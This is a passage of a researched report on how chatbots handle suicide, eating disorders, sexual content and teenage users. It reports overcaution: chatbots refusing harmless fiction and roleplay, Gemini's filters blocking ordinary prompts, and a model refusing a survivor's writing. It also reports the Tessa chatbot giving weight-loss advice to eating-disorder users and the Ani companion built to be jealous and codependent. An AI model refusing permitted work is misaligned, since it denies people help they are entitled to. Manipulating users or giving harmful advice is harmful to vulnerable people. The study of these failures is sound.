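Stories can also help. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2010) classified 497 Austrian newspaper items about suicide and compared them with local suicide rates in the following week. Rates tended to fall after articles about people who had suicidal thoughts but coped without attempting suicide. The researchers named this the Papageno effect, after the birdcatcher in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, who despairs until three boys remind him of other options.

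A correlation in one country's newspapers over six months is weak evidence, but later randomised trials lend it some support. A 2022 review of such trials by Niederkrotenthaler's group found that stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts in vulnerable people, by about 0.2 standard deviations. It found no clear change in willingness to seek help, and the trials were far too small to show whether such stories prevent deaths.

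In 2017 the rapper Logic released a song about a suicidal man who calls a helpline and recovers. Its title was the phone number of the American suicide helpline. During the 34 days when the song attracted the most public attention, the helpline received about 7% more calls than expected, and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5% (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2021). Something else may have contributed to that fall, but the song did no visible harm by depicting despair.

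### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

In March 2017 Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a schoolgirl who kills herself and leaves recordings for the people she blames. Suicide-prevention groups objected to the detailed depiction of her death and to the way the recordings gave her a kind of power over her classmates afterwards.

Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues (2019) used American death records from 2013 onwards to predict how many young people would have died by suicide without the series. Among those aged 10 to 17, the rate in April 2017 was 28.9% above the prediction, with a confidence interval of roughly 9% to 53%. The team estimated 195 additional deaths by the end of the year and found no such rise among adults.

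The rise was statistically significant only among boys, although the series is about a girl. Boys' suicides had also already risen in March, before the release, when viewers could have seen at most a trailer. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2019) analysed suicides among people aged 10 to 19 over three months and found a 13.3% excess, or 94 deaths, with a proportionally larger rise among girls. Their result supports a harmful effect but differs from Bridge's on which sex was more affected.

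Daniel Romer (2020), of the University of Pennsylvania, reanalysed Bridge's data. Youth suicide had been rising for years, and a high month tends to follow another high month, so Romer used a model that removed both patterns before looking for an effect. After this adjustment, the figure for boys was no higher in April than in March. Girls showed a small rise in April alone, but it could easily have been chance. Romer concluded that it is difficult to blame the series on the basis of monthly national totals. Bridge's team replied that the association was still present in a proper reanalysis.

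Romer, Florian Arendt and others had also surveyed 729 young adults before and after the second season. Viewers who gave up partway reported a higher risk of future suicide than people who hadn't watched. Students who finished the season reported less self-harm than those who hadn't seen it. People chose whether to stop, so distress may have caused them to stop watching. Still, the series may have helped some viewers and harmed others, which a national total would hide.

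The series may well have contributed to some deaths, but nobody can reliably say how many. Netflix cut the death scene in July 2019. The research on news coverage and *Casualty* is better evidence for leaving methods out of fiction, so the argument holds without this case.

### Which media guidelines suit a private conversation

The World Health Organization publishes advice for journalists on reporting suicide, and separate advice for stage and screen writers on portraying it. Such guidelines seem to work when editors follow them. Austrian experts issued guidelines in 1987 after heavy coverage of a series of suicides in Vienna, and similar suicides fell by more than 80% within six months. Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck (2007) estimated that the guidelines were associated with 81 fewer suicides a year nationally, although the confidence interval was wide (13 to 149).

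They were written for a mass audience. A front-page story might put very few of its readers at risk, but it has millions of them, and the newspaper can't tell which ones are vulnerable. A chatbot writes for one reader and may have a good deal of information about them.

| Advice to the media | In a private conversation |
|---|---|
| Leave out the method and the place | Applies fully, to facts and to fiction |
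| Don't present suicide as a solution, or as the result of a single cause | Applies to the chatbot's own replies and to a story as a whole, though a character may believe it |
| Avoid prominent or repeated coverage | A chat has no front page, but a user and a chatbot can return to the same death every evening |
| Publish stories of people who coped | Useful to someone who wants one, but tactless as a first answer to someone who has just confided in the chatbot |
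| Tell readers where to find help | Applies, but a chatbot can also ask how the person is and respond to the answer |

The guidelines cover writing for the public. They don't advise against talking to a suicidal person, and a developer that cited them as a reason to avoid such conversations would be misusing them.

### Why eating disorders are harder

Advice about eating has legitimate uses, unlike advice on a safe amount of self-harm. A man whose doctor has told him to lose weight can reasonably ask a chatbot for a daily calorie target and a week of meals. The same plan could lead a woman recovering from anorexia to start counting calories again. A chatbot can't rely on weight to tell them apart, because many people with eating disorders are not thin. A filter wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would mostly flag people who are dieting safely, much as the filter in the earlier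 example mostly flagged harmless writers.

Willison, who compares successive versions of Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude, found a new section on disordered eating in one of them. If a user shows signs of it, Claude should give "no specific numbers, targets, or step-by-step plans" for food or exercise in the rest of the conversation, even to support a healthier goal or illustrate a danger. Anthropic's *System Prompts* has a comparable rule for child safety, that after one refusal Claude should be more cautious about every later request in the conversation.

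The rule is right that figures can do harm even when given with good intentions. A warning that people become ill below a certain weight, for example, can give a sufferer a target. OpenAI's sample reply to the user who wants to starve unnoticed looks weaker, because it ends by offering "alternative ways to get to what you want" to someone who wants to be thinner. A model that followed this example could go from expressing sympathy to suggesting a diet within two messages.

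But Anthropic's rule seems to forbid Claude from turning a dietitian's meal plan into a shopping list for a patient in recovery. Dietitians often give these patients plans with exact portions, because deciding how much to eat is the hardest part for them. Copying figures that a clinician has already chosen is different from inventing new ones, and the rule would be better with an exception for it.

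Researchers have studied portrayals of eating disorders less than portrayals of suicide. In one experiment, Scarlett Jett and colleagues (2010) had healthy female students look at websites that present eating disorders as a way of life. The students ate about a fifth less over the following week. Emily Troscianko (2018), working with the British charity Beat, surveyed 885 people, most of whom had had an eating disorder, about their reading. They generally said that fiction about eating disorders worsened their mood and their eating, while their favourite fiction on other subjects tended to help. Some had deliberately looked for books that would make them more ill.

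The people in Troscianko's survey volunteered for it and judged their own reactions, so the survey can't establish how the books affected them. Its results are still a reason to be cautious about assuming that a serious, disapproving novel about anorexia must be good for people who have it, since a sad ending may not help a reader who came for the details.

### Tessa

In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) learned how easily ordinary diet advice could reach people it could harm. That March, it told its helpline staff, who had just voted to form a union, that it would close the telephone service it had run for more than twenty years. It planned to direct people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa.

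Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St Louis and colleagues had designed Tessa to deliver a short course on preventing eating disorders, using answers written in advance. In their 2022 trial, they assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either to Tessa or to a waiting list. After three months, the women who had used Tessa worried less about weight and shape than those on the waiting list, by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small but real benefit for a cheap programme.

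In late May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell, who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published what it told her. It had recommended that she lose weight, follow a daily target for eating less and weigh herself regularly. The psychologist Alexis Conason got similar answers. NEDA took Tessa offline within about a day.

Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a feature that generated new answers with AI. Its chief executive said NEDA's contract allowed this, while NEDA said nobody had told it. Fitzsimmons-Craft's trial had tested the scripted version, so its results no longer applied to what people were using.

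Tessa's weight-loss advice would have looked unremarkable in a magazine, and doctors give the same advice to some patients every day. It was dangerous because an eating disorders charity was giving it to people who had come there because they were ill. NEDA had earlier said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa without complaints of this kind. That isn't very reassuring, because someone who wants to lose weight and gets help with it has little reason to complain.

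### A scene of relapse

Suppose an adult novelist asks for a scene in which Ruth, who has been well for three years after anorexia, relapses in the week after her mother's funeral. The novelist wants it to be truthful and doesn't want a rescue at the end. A chatbot could write something like this:

> Her sister had cooked. Afterwards Ruth couldn't remember what they had talked about, only that she had lied once and that it had been easy. Walking home, she felt for the first time since the funeral that she was good at something. She stood outside her front door for a long while, because she had felt this before and knew what it would be like to live with it again.

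The passage shows that the relapse feels like an achievement, which is the most dangerous thing about it. Leaving that out would make the passage safer but false, and readers wouldn't understand why Ruth goes back to an illness that nearly killed her. Ruth's knowledge of what the feeling leads to keeps the passage from encouraging anyone. The scene can go on to show her tiredness, her sister's growing suspicion and how small her life has become by the end of the month, but it doesn't need to promise that she will recover.

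The passage leaves out what Ruth ate, what she weighs and how she deceived her sister. The lie is more disturbing without the details because the reader's attention stays on how easy it was. If the novelist wants Ruth to weigh herself, Ruth can read the number twice and put the scales back very carefully without the reader ever seeing the number.

Some novelists would lose something if a chatbot left out the figures. In Laurie Halse Anderson's *Wintergirls* (2009), the narrator attaches a calorie count to almost everything she eats, and the figures make her obsession oppressive in a way that summary might not. A chatbot can get fairly close to that effect by having Ruth count, lose her place and start again, and a novelist who wants the figures can type them in. Given what Troscianko's respondents said about such books, it seems reasonable for a chatbot to leave the figures out.

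The answer should change if the novelist mentions that she has stopped eating lunch herself and wants Ruth to be "better at it" than she is. She may still be writing a novel, but the chatbot should stop drafting and talk to her about her own eating. If a fifteen-year-old asks for the scene, it might be wiser to write it from the point of view of Ruth's worried sister than from that of Ruth as she relapses.

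### Do caution and helpline messages isolate people?

Critics of these safeguards argue that a person in despair who is given a telephone number will feel that even a machine can't cope with them. Steven Siddals and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 volunteers who had used chatbots for emotional support. Many valued the chatbots highly, but some said that safety messages had interrupted them at a vulnerable moment and felt like rejection. A sample this small can't establish how common that reaction is, but it is plausible.

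The evidence is against the fear that talking about suicide plants the idea. Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies in which researchers asked people about suicidal thoughts. None found a statistically significant increase in such thoughts afterwards, and some suggested that asking helped.

The objection therefore applies to Meta's plan not to engage with teenagers at all on these subjects. It applies much less to OpenAI's written rules, which treat a referral alone as a failure and forbid the model to abandon the conversation. It hardly applies to the ban on providing methods, because a person can feel thoroughly listened to without being given a method.

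Some evidence suggests that helplines help suicidal callers. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis lines at the beginning and end of their calls, and found that their intent to die had fallen. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have felt better anyway. A trained person on the telephone can also arrange for somebody to visit the caller, which a chatbot usually can't.

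How a chatbot offers the helpline number probably matters a good deal. The same paragraph pasted under every message will feel like a dismissal. That is unlikely if the chatbot first acknowledges what the person has said, asks whether they are safe, mentions the helpline as someone else to talk to, and then continues the conversation. Ruth's author, who is well and on her ninth draft, needs to see the number once at most. If it appears nine times, she will have stopped reading it before she ever needs it.

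## What may adults have written about abuse, violence and sex?

A chatbot can write Ruth's relapse for an adult novelist as long as it leaves out the figures, and the large developers treat most dark subjects in much the same way. They agree much less about sex. OpenAI has been considering since 2024 whether ChatGPT should write erotica for adults, while xAI gives Grok's users an animated girlfriend who flirts with them.

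### OpenAI's rule on erotica, sexual violence and gore

OpenAI's October 2025 rule restricts erotica, extreme gore and "depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities" in text, pictures and sound. It has an exception for artistic and similar contexts.

The rule doesn't mention ordinary violence, so the model needs no exemption to write a story in which a husband beats his wife. It does need one if he rapes her, and a serious novel should qualify. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which bind users rather than the model, also forbade people to use its services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". That phrase most likely refers to acts such as faking sexual images of a real woman, because it appears in a list with threats, harassment and defamation, which have real victims. Read literally, though, it might also include the novel.

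The word "illegal" is a poor choice because OpenAI doesn't say whose law it means. About sixty countries criminalise sex between men, so a love story set in one of them could depict an illegal sexual activity. OpenAI presumably didn't intend to restrict that story more than one set where sex between men is legal.

In OpenAI's example of the steamy story on a train, the approved reply ends the scene early and tells the user that it is leaving out the explicit part. In another example, a user asks what happens physically during intercourse, and OpenAI marks a refusal to discuss "erotic content" as a violation.

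OpenAI gives no example of an explicit scene that does qualify as art, which is where a model most needs guidance. A chatbot may have to judge a request from one sentence by a stranger, whereas the London jury that decided in 1960 that Penguin could publish D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover* had the whole novel to read and heard 35 defence witnesses.

An app builder can supply some of that context. A company that sells software to novelists could tell the model it is helping with literary fiction, which should make the artistic exception easier to apply. But the rule takes priority over an app builder's instructions, so the company can't use them to permit erotica.

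### What other companies allow

The table compares OpenAI's rule with the policies that Anthropic, Google, xAI and the companion service Character.AI had published by early 2026.

| Company | Explicit fiction about adults | Whether a business can unlock it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only in artistic or other suitable contexts | No, although it can supply context |
| Anthropic | Forbidden, along with erotic chat | No |
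| Google | Forbidden in the Gemini app, with some allowance for artistic purposes | It can turn off an adjustable filter for sexual content, but Google's policy still bans pornography |
| xAI | Allowed, including dark and violent themes | There is little to unlock, though users may not make pornographic likenesses of real people |
| Character.AI | Forbidden, even for adults | No, and people who create characters can't unlock it either |

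As written, Anthropic's rule on sexual content is stricter than OpenAI's because it has no artistic exception. Anthropic is more flexible about violence and lets a business ask Claude to depict it in fiction. Under Google's guidelines, Gemini should avoid gratuitous gore, whether real or fictional.

If a business turns off Google's filter, Google no longer automatically blocks replies that the filter rates as sexual. This could help a publisher whose historical novels keep getting blocked, but it doesn't give the publisher permission to sell pornography.

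xAI went furthest when it launched its companions in July 2025. The best known was Ani, a blonde anime character in a short black dress who spoke aloud and kept an affection score for each user. Users who raised the score by flirting could get her to appear in lingerie. Instructions that users extracted from the app described Ani as the user's girlfriend in a codependent relationship and told her to be extremely jealous. Apple's App Store listed Grok as suitable for children from the age of 12 at the time.

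Ani's jealousy seems worse than her lingerie, though the lingerie attracted most of the attention. xAI had designed the character to object if a user went out with friends, which an erotic story can't do. OpenAI's rule against relationships that undermine a user's human ones would forbid that behaviour even if Ani never undressed.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI wrote in its first Model Spec, in May 2024, that it was exploring whether it could responsibly let people generate sexual content in age-appropriate contexts. Many users and developers liked the idea, and the company began referring to a "grown-up mode". It ruled out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn from the start.

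OpenAI announced the next version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), promising freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions". Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, said at the time that no single set of standards would please everyone, according to The Decoder. Her point is a good argument for letting adults adjust the limits themselves.

In August 2025, the interviewer Cleo Abram asked Sam Altman for a decision that was good for the world but bad for OpenAI's growth, and he replied that the company hadn't put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. But two months later he promised erotica for verified adults from December. He explained that ChatGPT had been restrictive to protect people with mental-health problems, and that new tools now let OpenAI relax the rules in most cases (eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules*). He said the mode would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator.

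OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December. That month, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo telling them to concentrate on the core product through the first quarter of 2026, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*. In March, OpenAI told Axios that it was postponing the mode again because other upgrades mattered more, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* reports.

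Advisers also objected to the mode itself, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports. They warned of unhealthy attachment and mentioned suicides linked to chatbots. The summary adds that failed age checks could have exposed millions of minors to explicit material.

On 26 March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely after criticism from staff and investors. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product. TechSpot reports that OpenAI confirmed the hold and said it was refocusing on other products, which was also its reason for closing its video app, Sora.

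If OpenAI merely lacked staff, the mode could return once other projects were finished, but if the company doesn't know what months of sexual conversation do to people, it may wait years for an answer. The second reason fits badly with Altman's statement in October that new tools had dealt with the mental-health risks. Those tools may have helped ChatGPT to recognise a user in crisis, but a user who is content and increasingly attached is a different problem.

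In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date, and the existing restrictions on erotica remained in place, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### A novel, an erotic story and a lover

Suppose three adults each open a chatbot. One is writing a novel about Nora, whose husband Martin controls her money, reads her messages and sometimes rapes her. Another wants an explicit story about two divorced people who meet on a beekeeping course. The third, a widower, wants the chatbot to be his lover, remember what he tells it and role-play sex with him every night.

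A rule that suits one of these three requests will probably be wrong for another, even though all three involve sex between adults.

A rule that the chatbot must stop before a scene becomes explicit would do little harm to the beekeepers' story, though its reader may be disappointed. The same rule could seriously damage Nora's novel. Novelists often end a love scene at the bedroom door, so if the chatbot ends a rape there, readers may think she consented. They need to know that she said no, that Martin heard her, and how carefully she made breakfast the next morning. A chatbot can write all of that without anatomical detail, but only if it treats her refusal as part of the story rather than as forbidden material.

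The same rule does little for the widower. The chatbot could keep every message clean and still become the only one he talks to.

A developer could instead require everyone in a sexual scene to consent. That works for the beekeepers, but it would forbid the subject of Nora's novel. It also wouldn't protect the widower, because a chatbot lover will consent to anything its developer permits.

Limiting the relationship would make more sense for him. The chatbot could remind him that it is an AI, decline to say that it loves him, and ask whether he is seeing his daughter. But Nora's author may also use the chatbot for six hours a day, and a reminder to see her family would be an irritating interruption to her writing.

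Unlike the other requests, her novel risks teaching readers how to track someone's phone. If Martin tracks Nora's, the chatbot should leave out how he does it. Martin can instead mention over dinner a street she walked down that afternoon.

Roleplay also complicates the example of the novel. A woman who has left a man like Martin might ask the chatbot to play him so she can practise refusing to meet him. OpenAI's rule against abusing people allows this in principle, because users can explicitly ask for insults. In one approved example, a short, balding professor asks the model to mock him, and it does. The rehearsal could be useful, but the chatbot should check how she is and stop if the roleplay frightens her. It also shouldn't make Martin as persuasive as it can, because she wants to practise refusing him.

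The categories overlap most in dark romance, a popular genre of erotica about abuse. The hero may stalk, imprison or force himself on the heroine before she falls in love with him. Many of the genre's readers are women. In a survey of 355 female students by Jenny Bivona and Joseph Critelli (2009), 62% said they had had a fantasy about forced sex. Having such a fantasy doesn't mean wanting it to happen, and the person imagining it controls everything that happens.

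Some people worry that such stories make real abuse seem acceptable. Gert Martin Hald and colleagues (2010) combined nine surveys of men and found that those who used more pornography were somewhat more likely to hold attitudes that excuse violence against women. The link was stronger for violent pornography. But men who already held those attitudes may have sought out pornography, and the surveys weren't about novels. This evidence doesn't justify forbidding adults a genre that ordinary bookshops sell. A chatbot should respond differently, though, if the user says the hero is based on her boyfriend.

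### How often do chatbots refuse legitimate fiction?

Writers have complained for years that chatbots refuse violent scenes or rewrite them so that nobody gets hurt. Few researchers have measured how often this happens in fiction, and general tests of over-refusal consist mostly of short factual questions.

Yaaseen Mahomed and colleagues (2024) came closest, by running scripts for popular television shows through the moderation filter that OpenAI offers to developers. The filter flagged nearly 70% of the real scripts and nearly 20% of those that ChatGPT wrote. A flag doesn't by itself stop ChatGPT from writing anything, so these are not refusal rates. OpenAI has also since replaced the models that the team used. Still, a developer who blocked everything the filter flagged would have blocked most of the real scripts.

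Piotr Mirowski and colleagues (2024) asked 20 professional comedians, many of them at the Edinburgh Fringe, to write with chatbots. The comedians found the results bland, and one compared them to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s". Another said that a chatbot had declined to write a comic monologue about an Asian woman but had written one about a white man. Twenty comedians are too few to show how often chatbots refuse such requests, but the second complaint points to a problem that a refusal rate wouldn't show. If a model treats any mention of a group as a possible insult, members of that group will find it hardest to write about themselves.

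Complaints continued in 2026, when users said that an August update to Google's Gemini app had made it refuse harmless stories and roleplay, according to *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) on The AI Downside, an anonymous blog that collects complaints about AI. One user reported that the app had treated a question about document formatting as a security risk. The app's rating in Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed, though angry users are more likely to leave reviews than contented ones. The blog also cites a tester's report that Gemini's filters blocked innocent creative work while missing explicit images, but the tester posted it on 9 August, more than two weeks before the update, so it can't show what the update changed. The complaints make it plausible that the update tightened Gemini's filters, but they don't show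 how many stories Gemini refused.

Some frustration with ChatGPT comes from a mismatch between OpenAI's rules for users and its rules for the model. The company's 2025 usage policies didn't list consensual erotica among the things users may not seek, but the Model Spec told the model not to write it in most contexts, so users could follow every rule that applied to them and still be refused. The title of a post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, is a fair description of this mismatch. The post complains that ChatGPT ruled out ever allowing explicit content, even though Altman had just promised erotica. ChatGPT's answer isn't evidence about the company's plans, because a model generally has no information about them beyond what was in its training data or what it can look up.

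Survivors of abuse have more at stake than most writers. A woman who asks for help with a chapter about her former husband and gets a warning about sensitive content may conclude that her life is unfit to write about. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Researchers could do so fairly easily by asking survivors for non-graphic passages they had wanted help with and recording which ones each chatbot refused or softened.

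Writing about trauma seems to help people a little. Joanne Frattaroli (2006) combined 146 randomised studies in which some participants wrote about upsetting experiences or their feelings, and found a small average benefit to their health and mood. Those participants wrote their own words, so a chatbot may preserve that benefit if it helps a survivor work out the order of events or find a better verb, but may not if it writes the whole chapter.

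Novelists who tire of chatbots' refusals can use specialist tools. Sudowrite, which makes AI software for fiction writers, released its own model in 2025 and advertises that the model will write about sex and violence. Such tools help people who write fiction regularly and can pay for them, but a survivor who wants help with a single chapter is more likely to use the chatbot already on her phone.

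### Should adults be able to unlock explicit content?

Shortly after his October 2025 promise, Altman defended adult freedom, writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Erotic fiction is legal for adults in most countries where ChatGPT operates, and plenty of people enjoy it without harming anyone. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) say the company wants to maximise users' control over how they use its tools. Its October 2026 Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A chatbot that tastefully fades out instead of writing the scene an adult asked for comes close to doing that.

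People's freedom to read erotica doesn't oblige any particular company to write it. A bookshop can decline to stock it, and customers can go to another shop. But this argument is weaker when a handful of companies supply the models behind most writing tools. If they all refuse, a novelist who writes about sex will have worse tools than one who writes about murder.

The objection about dependence applies more to the widower than to the reader of the beekeepers' story. The clearest evidence comes from Replika, a companion app that let paying users have erotic roleplay with their chatbots. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children. Luka removed erotic roleplay for everyone at about the same time. Many users were distraught, and moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide-prevention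 resources. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2024) studied what users wrote and also ran surveys and experiments. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else, and mourned it. In one survey, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their chatbot than to their best human friend.

A defender of these relationships could reply that the distress came from Luka's decision to end them, and that they had made people happy until then. Some of the users were ill, bereaved or isolated, and might not have found a human partner otherwise. People also grow attached to chatbots that never flirt, so the attachment doesn't require sex.

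The reply is somewhat persuasive, but it also strengthens the case for waiting, because a regulator, a lawsuit or a new model could force any company to end such relationships. OpenAI was therefore sensible to study attachment first, though it would have been better to do so before promising a launch date.

Age checks can also make mistakes. If 20 million teenagers used a chatbot and its age check mistook 5% of them for adults, a million teenagers could unlock explicit material. These figures are invented, but even a low error rate would misclassify many teenagers on any service that large.

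Altman's promise already limited erotica to verified adults. Checking an identity document should produce fewer mistakes than estimating age from behaviour. But it doesn't stop a fifteen-year-old from using his father's account, and it links adults' legal names to their sexual fantasies. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users from a contractor. A leak that also included erotic conversations would be much worse. Someone like Nora, whose husband reads her messages, might be in danger if one of those messages mentioned the conversations.

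Age checks are a reason to restrict the beekeepers' story to adults but a poor reason to refuse it to everyone. Online bookshops sell more explicit stories with weaker checks. However, a chatbot can write to order, endlessly and often for free, so it is fair to expect stronger checks from it than from a bookshop.

A developer could therefore let verified adults have explicit stories without allowing the chatbot to play their lover. OpenAI's "adult mode" would have been easier to defend with that limit, because its advisers' reported worries about attachment were mostly about the relationship. Stories and relationships would still be hard to separate in practice, because an adult who asks for a new chapter every night can gradually form a relationship with a character, as a teenager can.

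## How are the rules put into effect?

A rule that permits something for adults but not teenagers works only if the company can tell the two groups apart and the model applies the rule to whatever a user types. ChatGPT relies on several layers to do this, each using different information.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old called Maya has spent two weeks writing a story with ChatGPT about Ida, a runner who is eating less and less. One evening Maya types, "What did Ida have for dinner?" ChatGPT has already classed her account as a teenager's or an adult's, which affects the instructions sent with her message. The model writes a reply, and classifiers check both her message and the reply for signs of danger. If they flag something serious, trained staff may review it and alert a parent. But because the question looks harmless, these safeguards could all work as designed and still fail to flag it.

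### Deciding who is a teenager

OpenAI asks for users' ages when they sign up, and since January 2026 it has also estimated them. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as account age, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns and stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people talk about. The estimate can override a stated birth date and move an account to the teenage settings after months of adult use.

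OpenAI has said that it defaults to the under-18 experience when it isn't confident of someone's age or has incomplete information. Adults who are placed in that experience can leave it by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both.

That default is sensible, but it may not work as described. Testers from Common Sense Media registered accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, many about puberty, school and needing lifts from their parents. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, yet none of the accounts moved to the teenage settings. OpenAI's system may need more than a week of evidence, but a week-old account whose owner claims to be 13 is surely a case of incomplete information. The test also shows how poorly the layers can share information, because the model responded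 to the user's stated age while the account kept its adult settings.

Other companies' age measures differ mainly in what a suspected minor loses access to. The table shows the measures Character.AI, Meta and Anthropic had announced by January 2026, alongside OpenAI's current system.

| Company | How it identifies minors | What a suspected minor loses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stated age and age prediction | Some content and features, but not the chatbot |
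| Character.AI | Its own age model, combined with outside checks such as Persona | Open-ended chat with characters |
| Meta | Stated birthday, and age prediction for people who claim to be adults | AI characters, but not the Meta AI assistant |
| Anthropic | Users confirm that they are 18, and a classifier flags those who say in a chat that they are younger | The account, if a review confirms it |

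Anthropic's classifier looks for the kind of statement about age that OpenAI's system failed to act on in the test. But a teenager who knows that Anthropic closes minors' accounts has a good reason not to mention her age. Anthropic said in December 2025 that it was working on detecting subtler signs. Teenagers have less reason to lie to OpenAI, because they can keep using a useful chatbot after being identified as minors. Mistakes about age matter most at Character.AI, where a teenager who passes as an adult regains the open-ended companion chat that the company withdrew from minors.

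### What ChatGPT for Teens consists of

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, is "a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers, and interface features", according to Common Sense Media. OpenAI applies these to any account it knows or believes to be a teenager's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, called it a separate version of the chatbot, but teenagers get a different experience, not a separate model.

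OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes replies more cautious about gore, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Teenagers can't turn it off. A parent with a linked account may be able to, but the other protections for teenagers stay on. In January, OpenAI's list of content it would reduce for suspected minors also included depictions of self-harm. The current list doesn't mention them, but both lists give only examples, so the omission may not be significant.

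Changes to the setting don't always affect existing conversations. If Maya's parents switched it back on halfway through her story, ChatGPT might apply it to a chemistry question in a new conversation but not to the rest of the story.

Other features limit how long teenagers talk, whatever the subject. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break, and parents can set Quiet Hours during which it is unavailable.

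Because the model is shared, much depends on how well instructions can change its behaviour. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 chatbots and 32,555 simulated conversations, in which another model played a teenager in scenarios written by clinicians. The study ran the conversations with and without an instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and discourage emotional dependence. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety checks without the instruction and 24.9% with it.

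The improvement was uneven. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of relevant cases. Instructions seem to work well for stopping recognisable behaviour, such as inviting a teenager to rely on the chatbot, but they can't do much if the model doesn't detect the warning signs. The researchers tested the models through the interfaces that app builders use, so the results don't reflect the alerts and other features of consumer apps.

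### From a written rule to a reply

Instructions can only adjust behavior that a model has learned in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used to train GPT-5 to give safe partial answers.

OpenAI first creates training examples by giving a model a user's request together with the relevant policy and telling it to consult the policy before answering. The model can answer in full, give general help without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something else. A judge model, which also has the policy, discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the chatbot on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the request, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

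In the second stage, the chatbot writes its own answers and graders score them for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. Its reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or, if that would be unsafe, by explaining the refusal and offering a useful alternative.

Suppose an adult novelist asks for a scene in which a character plans his suicide, including the method. The scores below are invented.

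| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene with a usable method | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The scene with a partial hint about the method | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| A bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The scene without the method | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the scores prevents good writing from making up for a dangerous method. If OpenAI added them instead, the first scene would score 0.9, nearly as much as the refusal's 1.1. With multiplication, the refusal still scores low despite being safe, so the scoring favors writing the scene and leaving out the method.

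The older approach taught a model to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. This made its answers depend heavily on wording. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave detailed instructions for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the question sounded technical, but refused a blunter question asking for the same information. Such a model handles fiction badly because it may refuse a novelist who says plainly that the book is about suicide, and help someone who disguises a request for a suicide method as an exercise in realism. Training that grades the answer encourages the model to consider what the scene contains.

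OpenAI compared the two approaches by training two otherwise similar models, one with each. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated the models' answers to requests about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the other's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%. This is good evidence that partial answers needn't make a model less safe. But OpenAI's wider tests covered illicit behaviour, erotica, hate and private data, and the company gave no separate results for self-harm or fiction.

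The graders can also introduce errors. If a grader treats every mention of suicide as unsafe, the scene without the method scores 0 and the model learns to refuse to write it, even though the written policy allows it.

### When a partial answer is still unsafe

Leaving out the practical steps doesn't always make an answer safe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. When models answered in general terms but stayed on the original topic, an automated grader judged 58% of the answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When models turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, the grader judged 19% unsafe.

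The requests were single messages about subjects such as fraud, weapons and hacking, not self-harm or sex. The result still suggests a better way to handle some stories. If Maya asks how Ida hides her illness from her mother, even a vague summary of Ida's tricks might give a reader ideas. ChatGPT could instead write a scene set on the evening Ida's mother begins to suspect, without describing the tricks.

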